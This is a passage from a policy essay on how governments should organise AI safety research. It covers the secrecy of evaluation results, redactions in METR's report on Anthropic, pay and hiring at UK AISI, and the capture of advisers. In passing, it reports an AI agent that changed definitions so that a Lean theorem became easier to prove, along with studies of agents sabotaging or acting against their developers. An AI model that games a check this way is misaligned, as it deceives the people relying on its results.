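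| Classified weapons knowledge | Hostile states and terrorists | Clearances and secure sites | National laboratories, cleared officials and contractors |
| Unreleased models and company methods | Competitors and thieves | Non-disclosure terms | In-house laboratories, specialist contractors, CRADA partners |
| Test questions | Anyone training a model | Private storage | Any tester that can manage without publishing them |
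| Findings that would help attackers | Attackers, until there is a fix | Delayed publication | Any tester in contact with the developer |

US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. When a model correctly answers a question about nuclear weapon design, the tester's notes may therefore be classified, and anyone who checks them would need a clearance. The national laboratories already have cleared staff and secure rooms, but few universities have them on campus. MIT does its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center near Boston that it has run since 1951.

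An unreleased model usually stays secret for weeks or months, while a company's training methods can be valuable for years. Government testers can offer companies some legal reassurance, because a US official who reveals trade secrets without authority can go to prison. An outside firm or nonprofit signs a non-disclosure agreement instead.

Small outside testers are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key it used to run public models in March. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection staff had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. Data held by governments can also be stolen. In 2015 the US personnel office revealed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for clearances.

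Test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them, so Scale keeps the DualChem questions private. But when a tester sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. The tester must either get the developer to promise not to keep the questions or run the model on the tester's own computers. The second option requires the developer to hand over the model's weights, which are its most valuable property.

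Findings that would help attackers usually need to stay secret only until somebody fixes the fault. Software security researchers commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish after a fix or a set period, often 90 days. Similarly, OpenAI repaired the faults from the American testing centre's work on ChatGPT Agent before describing them publicly. This approach doesn't work for an open model, because a fix can't reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

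Most alignment theory contains none of these secrets. Letting grant-funded researchers publish it freely therefore poses little security risk, and requiring official approval for each paper under a contract would slow the work needlessly.

### Two wartime failures

In 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not the tons estimated earlier. Its reports went to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee. The essay *Industrializing a small field* quotes the historian Richard Rhodes as saying that Briggs put the reports in his safe and did not show them to his committee. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States that summer, discovered what had happened and began lobbying American scientists.

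Vannevar Bush had also heard about the British work through his own contacts in London, so Briggs delayed the news by an unknown number of weeks but didn't stop it. Briggs was entitled to hold the reports and kept them secure. The arrangement was weak because only one person had to receive them, and nobody else was responsible for noticing that he hadn't passed them on. His bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of CAISI.

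General Groves later restricted information at the Manhattan Project so that people knew little beyond what their own jobs required. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium dissolved in water without knowing that water greatly reduces the amount needed to start a chain reaction. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and thought that smaller quantities were safe. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant. Feynman told the story years later and was its hero, but the problem he described follows directly from Groves's rule, which kept what physicists at Los Alamos knew about the hazard from the people at Oak Ridge who had to prevent an accident.

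Los Alamos was more open inside its fence. Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium at which scientists from different divisions discussed the whole project. Groves disliked this but accepted it, partly because the site was remote and the Army read the mail. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, gave the Soviet Union details of the implosion bomb. Stricter compartments might have limited what he could pass on, though he worked on implosion himself and would have known a great deal anyway.

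Los Alamos is a better model for secret AI evaluations than Groves's system of compartmentalisation, because chemists and the engineers who build safeguards need to compare their findings. Compartmentalisation suits routine work that people can do without knowing why it matters, but very little evaluation work is like that.

### Patent secrecy orders

The best evidence on the economic cost of secrecy comes from wartime patents. In 1940 Congress renewed a First World War law that let the Patent Office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the application secret, as NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* explains. During the war the office issued secrecy orders for more than 11,000 applications, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It cancelled nearly all of the orders when the war ended.

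Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden start and finish to study how secrecy affects invention. Gross, who also co-wrote the studies of OSRD, looked at whether companies kept working in the fields where they had received secrecy orders, whether the inventions reached the market, and whether other people built on them.

Companies that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the Patent Office lifted the orders. Secrecy also restricted commercial use of the secret inventions and reduced later inventions based on them. But Gross found that the policy apparently kept sensitive technology out of public view.

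The size of the effect is harder to judge because officials picked technology with military value, and demand for much of it would have fallen in 1945 with or without secrecy. Still, the effect could plausibly last, because a company that has moved its engineers to another subject and found customers there has little reason to move them back when a secrecy order ends.

An AI company could react in the same way. If a government classified a method the company had developed for detecting sabotage by AI systems, the company could not describe it to customers or openly recruit people to improve it. Its managers might then choose a next project that officials were less likely to classify. Gross's results are a reason for governments to classify narrowly and say in advance what the rules cover, especially in contracts with companies that could assign their researchers to other work.

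### The American reports that stopped

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly ordered CAISSI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributed the account to several people who had spoken to *The Wall Street Journal*. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. In November the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

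National security could justify withholding parts of such reports, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals. That justifies removing the method, but not withholding the model's score or the fact that a test took place. ABC News compares the centre with the government's car-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The comparison is imperfect because crash data doesn't help anyone attack a car, but it does illustrate what the public loses when a government tests a product and keeps all the results secret.

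One instruction could end CAISSI's reports because the researchers work for the government, which also owns their results. Outside partners have more freedom. Scale published DualChem's results in October, four months after the reported order, under its joint research agreement with the centre. A university with a grant would normally need no permission to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute is also an in-house laboratory and still publishes many of its findings, but a minister or president can choose to silence researchers who work for the government.

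### A secret testing framework

The White House has also kept its testing arrangements with AI companies confidential. It completed a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026) notes in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could affect how companies develop and use advanced AI.

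Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. The government sent it 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages did show that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was involved in the discussions. In October Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The administration had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but later declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

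Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, argues that secret terms known only to powerful officials and companies invite corruption, as well as mistakes that outsiders could have caught. Her organisation is a party to the dispute, but the point about mistakes holds whatever the administration's motives are, because university specialists can't point out that a test is missing from a list they haven't seen.

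Some of the framework may deserve protection. A company that knew the exact questions, or the score that would worry officials, could train its model to stay just below that score. But a government could publish who runs the tests, which risks they cover, how long they take and who sees the results, and this wouldn't help a company cheat or an attacker build anything.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

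CAISI's silence was a government decision, whereas Anthropic controlled what the public could read of METR's November 2026 assessment of the company. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

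Readers therefore have METR's estimate of the company's pace but not most of the reasons for it. This matters more than usual because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts would be most useful in interpreting evidence of this kind.

An earlier METR project had much less trouble with redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their developers' wishes. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because evidence that an agent misbehaved can be embarrassing, but evidence about why research is speeding up may show a rival how to speed up too.

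On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

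Byrne has the better argument on this point. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that rivals would learn from the missing material. That justifies withholding it from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in private. The company might reasonably worry that politicians would leak it, or that giving one parliament a confidential copy would lead many others to ask for one, but White did not make either argument in the letter.

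### Who has to learn of a finding?

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra was giving a personal view. The first reason is that competing AI companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents. Their researchers already read rivals' reports for this purpose, but the reports seldom contain enough detail to copy a method.

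Publication also brings in scientists outside the companies, who might accept different compromises between safety and speed because they would suffer from a disaster but gain less than company staff from moving fast. It lets people judge the investigators too, since a verdict alone doesn't show whether a tester worked carefully or did the company a favour. Cotra accepts that publication has limits. METR published its methods for an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the website Hugging Face, but not its prompts or code.

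Companies also have a serious case for restricting what is published. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A government that depends on voluntary access also has to be careful, because a company could refuse to show testers its next model if they published its methods.

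Anthropic's concern about speeding up rivals is harder to assess. If a faster race makes AI more dangerous, hiding a discovery that would speed up every developer is good for safety. Hiding it is also good for Anthropic's business, and outsiders who can't see the discovery can't tell how much each motive contributed to the decision.

How widely a finding is shared should depend on who can act on it. A fault in one product may need to be reported only to its developer, at least at first. A training method that makes models more reliable is most valuable if every developer can use it, so keeping it secret wastes much of the public money spent on it. Evidence that AI is rapidly accelerating research should go to governments even if it can't safely be shared with competitors. By this test, the case for secrecy is strongest for instructions for causing harm and weakest for general findings about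 whether safeguards work.

### Ways to release part of the truth

An agency can set a publication date before the work starts. The findings should then come out on that date unless officials can justify a further delay. The period has to fit the subject. The law on CRADAs allows commercially sensitive results to be withheld for five years, which is long enough for Anthropic to release about 20 new models at its recent pace. It would make more sense to publish a test of an unreleased model when the model comes out or when the developer fixes the fault.

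Testers can also split a set of questions at random, publish one half and keep the other private. Other researchers can then check the public half for errors. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. The private half gradually loses its value as testers use it on companies' computers, so somebody has to keep writing new questions. That ongoing work suits a permanent laboratory or a long contract.

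When material has to stay secret, an outside reviewer can read all of it and publish a judgement. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and its public review described the redactions and the company's argument. A reviewer with private access can also disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

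Since October, Anthropic has gone further and begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Such access is the most practical way to check evidence that can't be public, provided the reviewers can say when something important is missing. A government should guarantee that right in its research contracts and agreements with companies. Reviewers could then warn readers that a heavily edited report is incomplete without revealing the company's secrets. If Anthropic agreed, staff of Britain's AI Security Institute could read the full METR report for Byrne's committee and tell its members whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

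Sometimes officials can share a safeguard without the secret behind it. The NNSA's nuclear specialists did this when they gave Anthropic a list of warning signs instead of weapons designs. This works best when a developer needs to recognise dangerous material but not to understand why it is dangerous.

Urgent findings need a faster route. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes emergency reporting rules for a hypothetical government project to build very powerful AI. Under its proposal, researchers could also send a formal objection through a representative who kept them anonymous, and the process would have to resolve the objection rather than just record it. Nobody has tried this for AI on such a scale, but the emergency channel has a precedent in CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time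 for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. By 1979 it delivered each message to all recipients at once, so no single official could have held it back.

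## Which arrangement can attract and keep researchers?

An outside reviewer who reads a company's unredacted evidence needs the skill to judge it, and AI companies want to hire people with that skill. Governments can't match those companies' pay, but contracts, laboratories and grants differ in how close a government can get, how quickly it can make an offer, and what it can give a researcher besides money.

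### Pay

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for research scientists and engineers, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines a basic civil service wage with a technical allowance, and the allowance is almost half of the total at the top level. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of the basic wage into a pension, which is worth about £21,600 a year at that level. Since an older advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the institute has raised the basic wage and cut the allowance by the same amount, so the maximum is still £145,000.

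These salaries are high by academic standards. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offers its senior research associates less than UK AISI's lowest level. One of the Turing Institute's more junior posts is in a government-backed programme on AI security, so researchers doing related public work in the same city can earn very different amounts. UK AISI pays far more for its top scientific job, advertised in June 2026 (AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*).

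| Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|
| Research associate, Alan Turing Institute | £45,505 to £51,465 |
| Senior research associate, Alan Turing Institute | £57,000 to £58,482 |
| Researcher or engineer, UK AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Chief research officer, UK AISI | £230,000 to £240,000 |

The main US federal pay scale stops at about $197,000 in 2026, almost the same as UK AISI's £145,000 maximum for a researcher at October's exchange rate. With special permission, an agency can pay up to about $253,000 for a critical post. AI companies pay much more, mostly in shares. *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, nearly eight times UK AISI's maximum. A few very large awards can raise an average a lot, but a better pension would not close a gap this wide.

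Civil service pay limits apply only to government employees. The operator of a national laboratory, or a firm with a testing contract, sets its own salaries and includes them in its costs, so a government can buy the work of people it could not employ. A grant adds less to a senior researcher's income. NSF normally pays no more than two months of a professor's salary a year, and most of the remaining grant money goes to students, postdoctoral researchers and equipment.

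### Hiring rules

British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how UK AISI avoided the delay this causes. In 2024 the institute told the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that researchers in its field normally go from application to starting work in one week. The Commission then let it appoint a small number of specialists without open competition. The institute could fill only certain types of role this way, and had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly. It met these conditions, so the Commission let it hire more people this way and later extended the method to other organisations.

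Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, credited the process with bringing in world-class specialists, but Leung had helped devise it, so the appointments themselves are better evidence. The Civil Service Commission (2025) recorded a head of testing and a head of alignment among that April's exceptions. Such appointments are not rare across government, where the Commission counted 4,498 in 2024-25, about 7 percent of the total.

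The main drawback is that the jobs are temporary. Stuart (2024), the head of the Commission, told departments that an initial exception lasts up to two years. The head of testing was approved for 24 months. The institute can hire a specialist quickly, but it needs further approval or an open competition to keep them longer.

Security vetting also reduces the number of eligible candidates. UK AISI says it may be able to employ people of any nationality, but an older advert required a clearance for which applicants need at least two years of UK residence. For chemical and biological work, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* requires the highest level of vetting, which is mostly limited to UK nationals. An in-house laboratory can therefore recruit alignment theorists from most of the world, but it has far fewer candidates for weapons-related tests.

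In December 2023 the federal personnel office let American agencies hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of candidates. This can speed up hiring, but it doesn't raise the pay limit.

### Irving's move to government and out again

Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined UK AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help developers coordinate. He thought he could achieve more at the institute because very few senior researchers worked close to policy. He had also felt uneasy at AI companies, where safety work can speed up AI in general. He did not list pay among his reasons. All but one of the many people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice.

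Two years later Irving announced that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit there. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called the institute his favourite job to date and wrote that he had mixed feelings about leaving. He found that bureaucratic friction had decreased in many ways, because officials who see results tend to allow more freedom. He had seen technical research inform important policy choices, and had advised on the wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

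When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, with its newest models and huge computers. He now thinks that companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies and that independent researchers have much more scope than he had realised. He wrote that some of the institute's work was good because the institute was part of the government, and some simply because it was an independent organisation full of talented people.

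Resolution, a nonprofit first launched as Sequent, has founders including Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI's alignment team, Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics, and others from Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit. More of AISI's alignment researchers were due to follow. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to combine several kinds of alignment theory with experiments. The founders chose not to join an AI company because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles, and because they feared being drawn into the same urgent work as everyone else there.

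Resolution initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. It received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The total is about 1.8 times UK AISI's annual budget and more than four times what the Alignment Project has for 60 teams. Resolution says it pays well above academic and nonprofit norms, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer.

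The case shows that an in-house laboratory can attract a leading researcher from an AI company for much less money than the company pays, if the work is important and close to government decisions. It also shows how much a small team depends on a few people. Those who left came from the team that ran the Alignment Project, and their departure may help explain why the project's second round did not open that summer.

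Irving's departure is weak evidence that government drives good researchers away. He praised the job, although he had a reason to be polite because he planned to keep advising the institute. His family reasons explain the move to California, but not why several colleagues joined him or why he chose a nonprofit. Resolution's size and its freedom to choose its own research probably influenced those decisions. The public also keeps much of the benefit of his work, since he remains an adviser to the institute and Resolution plans to publish openly by default. Losing a weapons specialist would be worse, because secrecy rules would prevent them from continuing most of their work outside government.

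UK AISI lost another founding figure from full-time work in September 2026, when Leung stepped back because of personal circumstances and became its part-time vice-chair, alongside another part-time post at Stanford (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The institute can still offer new staff things a university can't easily provide, such as unreleased models, plenty of computing power and direct contact with the prime minister's office. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it has drawn top talent into government despite lower pay. They also report that in September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute, which regained access after 17 days. A longer interruption would have removed one of the best reasons to join.

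In October the AI Security Institute had eight openings. Four were general invitations to express interest, including one for research directors. Its search for a chief research officer took much longer than the one week it had told the Commission was normal. Shortlisted candidates faced a public-style interview, a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a final panel.

### Departures from the American centre

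CAISI has had more trouble keeping people. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, soon after the head of its parent institute, NIST, had left (Fortune (2025)). Later that month NIST prepared to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that this would gut the centre. The planned cuts targeted probationary employees, who have few protections against dismissal. A new laboratory is especially exposed to such cuts because many of its staff are recent hires.

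ABC News reported in November 2026 that more people had left the centre. It has also changed directors repeatedly, and in October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him before he had fully taken up the post (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)). That will make it harder to recruit other researchers from AI companies.

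These events show that a government laboratory can lose its staff for reasons unrelated to their work. But they are weak evidence about in-house laboratories in general, since UK AISI is also in-house and grew over the same period. Researchers at a university or testing firm are safer from cuts at a single agency if they have other sources of money.

### Should funders wait for applicants?

Vannevar Bush recruited OSRD's leaders personally, and they then brought in physicists they knew. *Industrializing a small field* argues that funders of AI safety should do the same instead of waiting for applications. Its example is a 2010 paper by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell on "covert" adversaries, who cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. Researchers now use this idea to study how one party could verify another's claims about its AI systems. The essay found no public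 sign that any AI safety funder had offered Aumann or Lindell money to continue the work.

A funder could have made such an offer privately, and the two may not want to change subject. Still, the suggestion addresses a weakness of open calls. The scientists with the most relevant skills often have secure jobs and full laboratories, and may never read an announcement about alignment. An official who visits them can learn what it would take to move a whole research group. The Alignment Project did attract cryptographers, but by the essay's count, only one of their grants is explicitly about verification.

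Active recruitment favours people officials already know, which was one of Truman's objections to letting scientists control public money. Bush could also recruit by appealing to a war that nearly everyone believed in. A government can get most of the benefits of active recruitment by seeking out promising researchers and then judging their proposals alongside everyone else's. An agency that awards research contracts has more freedom, because its officials can directly approach the best group for a task, as OSRD's sections did.

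### Training and secondments

Governments train researchers they do not employ mainly through grants. A professor with a three-year award can take on a doctoral student, who may later work for a company, a charity or the government. A testing contract rarely leaves time for this, and a laboratory can train only as many people as its staff can supervise.

Laboratories can lose the people they train when funding is interrupted. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt, Perlman and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow people in American laboratories that depended on one NIH grant. When renewal money arrived more than 30 days late, staff became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 percent. Roughly half of these people appeared to have left the country for good. The effects were larger for students and postdoctoral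 researchers than for professors.

Professors who keep working may turn to companies for money. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He, Howell and colleagues, 2023) examined large temporary cuts in federal funding for narrow research fields at 22 universities. The affected researchers published less, especially basic research, and companies owned more of their patents. In alignment, private money would come largely from AI developers and a few charities. Both studies give governments a further reason to hold regular grant competitions, even small ones.

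Governments can use secondments, as OSRD did, to borrow people who don't want to give up a permanent post. In the United States, a university or federally funded research center can lend a scientist to an agency for two years, extendable by two more, and the agency can reimburse the salary. Companies can't use this scheme. Britain's civil service also accepts secondees, though the Commission counts them as exceptions even when they have won an open competition. A secondment suits a professor who knows how to test one particular risk. But the professor then returns to the university, so a laboratory that relied on secondees would lack continuity.

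### Can AI agents do the work instead?

If AI agents could do most alignment research, a government could buy computing power and worry less about salaries. Resolution is partly betting on this, and plans to have agents run experiments and work out mathematics while people choose the questions and check the results.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes an early Resolution project to produce a computer-checked proof of a famous theorem about singularities, the points where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. The theorem gives a way to replace such a shape with a smooth one, and Resolution uses it to study how AI models learn. A Resolution researcher worked with agents to write a short plan for people to read and a 112-page plan that divided the proof into small steps. One agent then managed others, which did the mathematics and wrote it in Lean, a language that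 lets a computer check each step. The agents produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

That is close to a year's salary for a mid-level researcher at UK AISI, and exceeds one of Canada's early grants. Few mathematicians would have attempted the job by hand, because it would have taken so long. Resolution has already used the result to extend its theory of learning.

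However, the project was unusually well suited to agents because mathematicians had proved the theorem decades ago, the detailed plan closely followed their work, and Lean could reject a faulty step. But Lean can't check whether a statement means what the researcher intended. A funding applicant reported in Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* that an AI agent had occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. A person still has to read the definitions, which may be the hardest part of a new alignment theory to get right.

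Resolution's founders write that models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing, and they are not confident that automation will work in time. For now, agents let experienced researchers do far more, which makes these researchers more valuable and increases competition for them. The founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money the field can use, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by hiring from the same small group.

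Governments should therefore let grant holders spend much more on computing than a typical budget for two postdoctoral researchers allows. They should also keep paying for students. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that this will reduce opportunities for early-career researchers.

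## Which arrangement is hardest to capture?

The few people who can judge alignment research often know one another, and many have worked for both an AI company and a government. This makes it hard to find a tester, reviewer or official with no stake in the result. Capture, where research choices or findings are skewed to serve someone's interests, can happen in four main ways.

| Who gains influence | How they gain it | Most exposed arrangement |
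|---|---|---|
| Contractors | They help decide what the government buys | Research contracts |
| AI companies | They control models or money that researchers need | Any body that tests unreleased models |
| Political offices | They control jobs, budgets and publication | In-house laboratories |
| An established discipline | Its members fill the review panels | Peer-reviewed grants |

Grants are the hardest arrangement for a company or minister to capture, as long as there are several funders, because a researcher who publishes an unwelcome result can apply to another funder. But a grant does not give researchers access to unreleased models, and companies and politicians have the most at stake in research on those models.

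### Contractors who help choose the questions

The committee that ran OSRD's weapons research included the heads of MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs. Bell Labs belonged to the same telephone group as Western Electric, the largest company contractor. Another member, Richard Tolman, was a physicist at Caltech, which received more OSRD funding than any university except MIT. According to Gross and Sampat, the committee recruited other scientists largely from its members' personal networks.

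This is weak evidence that the committee chose badly, even though it looks bad. MIT was a sensible choice for radar, and OSRD only reimbursed costs, although the universities still gained equipment, staff and reputation. Nobody can say whether a committee with members from other universities would have sent the rocket money to Caltech. The medical branch's leaders also came from universities, including Johns Hopkins and Harvard, but its outside review committees protected it better from capture.

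The military also corrected OSRD's mistakes, because a radar set that didn't work would fail in the field no matter who had built it. An alignment funder would find out much later, if at all, that its advisers had steered money to a useless method.

By 1962 this kind of dependence had become permanent. Federal research spending had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to over $10 billion, and outside institutions did more than 80 percent of the work. David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, led the review known as the Bell Report. The Defense Science Board (1962), a panel of Pentagon advisers, reprinted much of his letter to Kennedy. Bell's group wanted to keep contracting, but warned that many individually sensible decisions to contract out work could together "erode the Government's ability to manage its research and development programs". Officials who had never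 done the research would have to take the contractor's word for what was possible, what it should cost and whether it had worked.

The group proposed that the government keep full-time scientists who were good enough to overrule outside advisers, which meant offering better pay, more interesting assignments and fewer layers of supervision. It also endorsed the already widely accepted rule that a firm advising the government on a major system may not compete to build it.

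The Defense Science Board agreed with most of this but feared that officials would use their expertise to tell contractors exactly what to do, driving away creative researchers. Of the 30 people the board consulted, 17 ran research in companies, nonprofits or university defence laboratories, so the objection came partly from people whom officials would supervise. The objection was still reasonable, given how many rules the national laboratories later accumulated. But supervision was needed because, as the board itself noted, the drive for profit pulls a company's research towards its existing skills and products.

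An AI testing firm has the same incentive. If it already sells a test of chemistry knowledge, it will tend to advise the government to test chemistry knowledge. Scale AI's agreement with the American testing centre carries this risk, although the government chose the subject. The EU AI Office, which buys most of its technical expertise, needs at least a few employees who could write the tests themselves.

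### Advisers with one main customer

The Pentagon's research centers were supposed to avoid the conflicts of interest of ordinary contractors. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces the centers' conflict rules to particular embarrassments. In the 1950s the Air Force hired a subsidiary of the company that became TRW to oversee its missile programme. The subsidiary saw government plans and other manufacturers' secrets, while its parent supplied the aircraft industry. After congressional investigations, the Air Force created the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation in 1960 to take over the work. Three-quarters of its staff came from the subsidiary, so the government kept their expertise without a parent company that could profit from it.

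Under the rules that emerged, a center may not compete for federal work, take commercial clients or manufacture products. Applied to AI, these rules would exclude a tester that also sells evaluations to the developers it tests. They would be hard to meet, because many of the most experienced outside testers work with AI developers.

The rules do much less to protect a center from its sponsor. RAND had left Douglas Aircraft so that it could give the Air Force impartial advice. After it declined to support the Air Force's position on the B-70 bomber, its 1961 budget initially fell by half, to $7 million. The Defense Department restored the money before the budget reached Congress, but relations stayed poor for years. Herman Kahn, a strategist who left RAND in 1961 to found his own institute, said he worried that RAND was becoming a captive of its client.

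The Army wanted to remove Ellis Johnson, the director of its Operations Research Office, but Johns Hopkins University, which ran the office under contract, refused to dismiss him. In 1961 they agreed to end the contract. The Army then transferred the office's staff and research, but not Johnson, to the new Research Analysis Corporation, whose initials one senior employee joked stood for "Relax and Cooperate".

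In both cases the sponsor punished the advisers for their independence, so they must have had some. RAND took the position it wanted, and Johns Hopkins protected its director for as long as it held the contract. A civil servant in Johnson's job would have had no university to refuse on his behalf. But these are only the disputes that became public, and the greater danger is that a center will learn from them and stop disagreeing with its sponsor. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) still listed the safeguards for the centers' objectivity among the issues that Congress and the Pentagon needed to examine.

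### The weapons laboratories and the test ban

The nuclear weapons laboratories advised presidents on whether to stop nuclear tests, although much of their own work depended on testing. In June 1957 Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller told President Eisenhower that a few more years of tests would produce "clean" bombs with very little radioactive fallout. Their advice made Eisenhower more reluctant to accept a ban. When the Senate considered a treaty in 1963 that banned all but underground tests, Teller opposed it, but Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it.

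The laboratories had a clearer interest in the debate over a complete ban. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, told President Carter that without testing, the country could not be sure its weapons would work. Agnew later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. Bradbury, by then retired, and two other weapons experts wrote to Carter that careful inspection and remanufacture could keep the weapons reliable. Carter never concluded a treaty, though the military's opposition and worsening relations with the Soviet Union also contributed.

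The United States stopped testing in 1992 and has maintained its warheads for more than thirty years without a nuclear explosion. That counts against the directors' advice, but it doesn't prove that they were captured or even wrong at the time. The laboratories later relied on supercomputers and experimental machines that did not exist in 1978. The directors probably believed what they told Carter, because they had spent their careers learning from tests.

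Hardly anyone without ties to the laboratories knew enough to help a government settle the question. The laboratories' best critics were former insiders who no longer needed the laboratories' money. An AI testing institute will likewise tend to conclude that the country needs more testing, so a government should ask some of the institute's former staff whether they agree.

### Does a sponsor's money change the findings?

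Medicine has much better evidence than weapons policy, because many sponsors pay for trials of similar drugs. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

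In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In about 90 percent of the company-sponsored trials, the sponsor's own drug came out ahead. Better drugs can't explain this result, because different companies' trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions.

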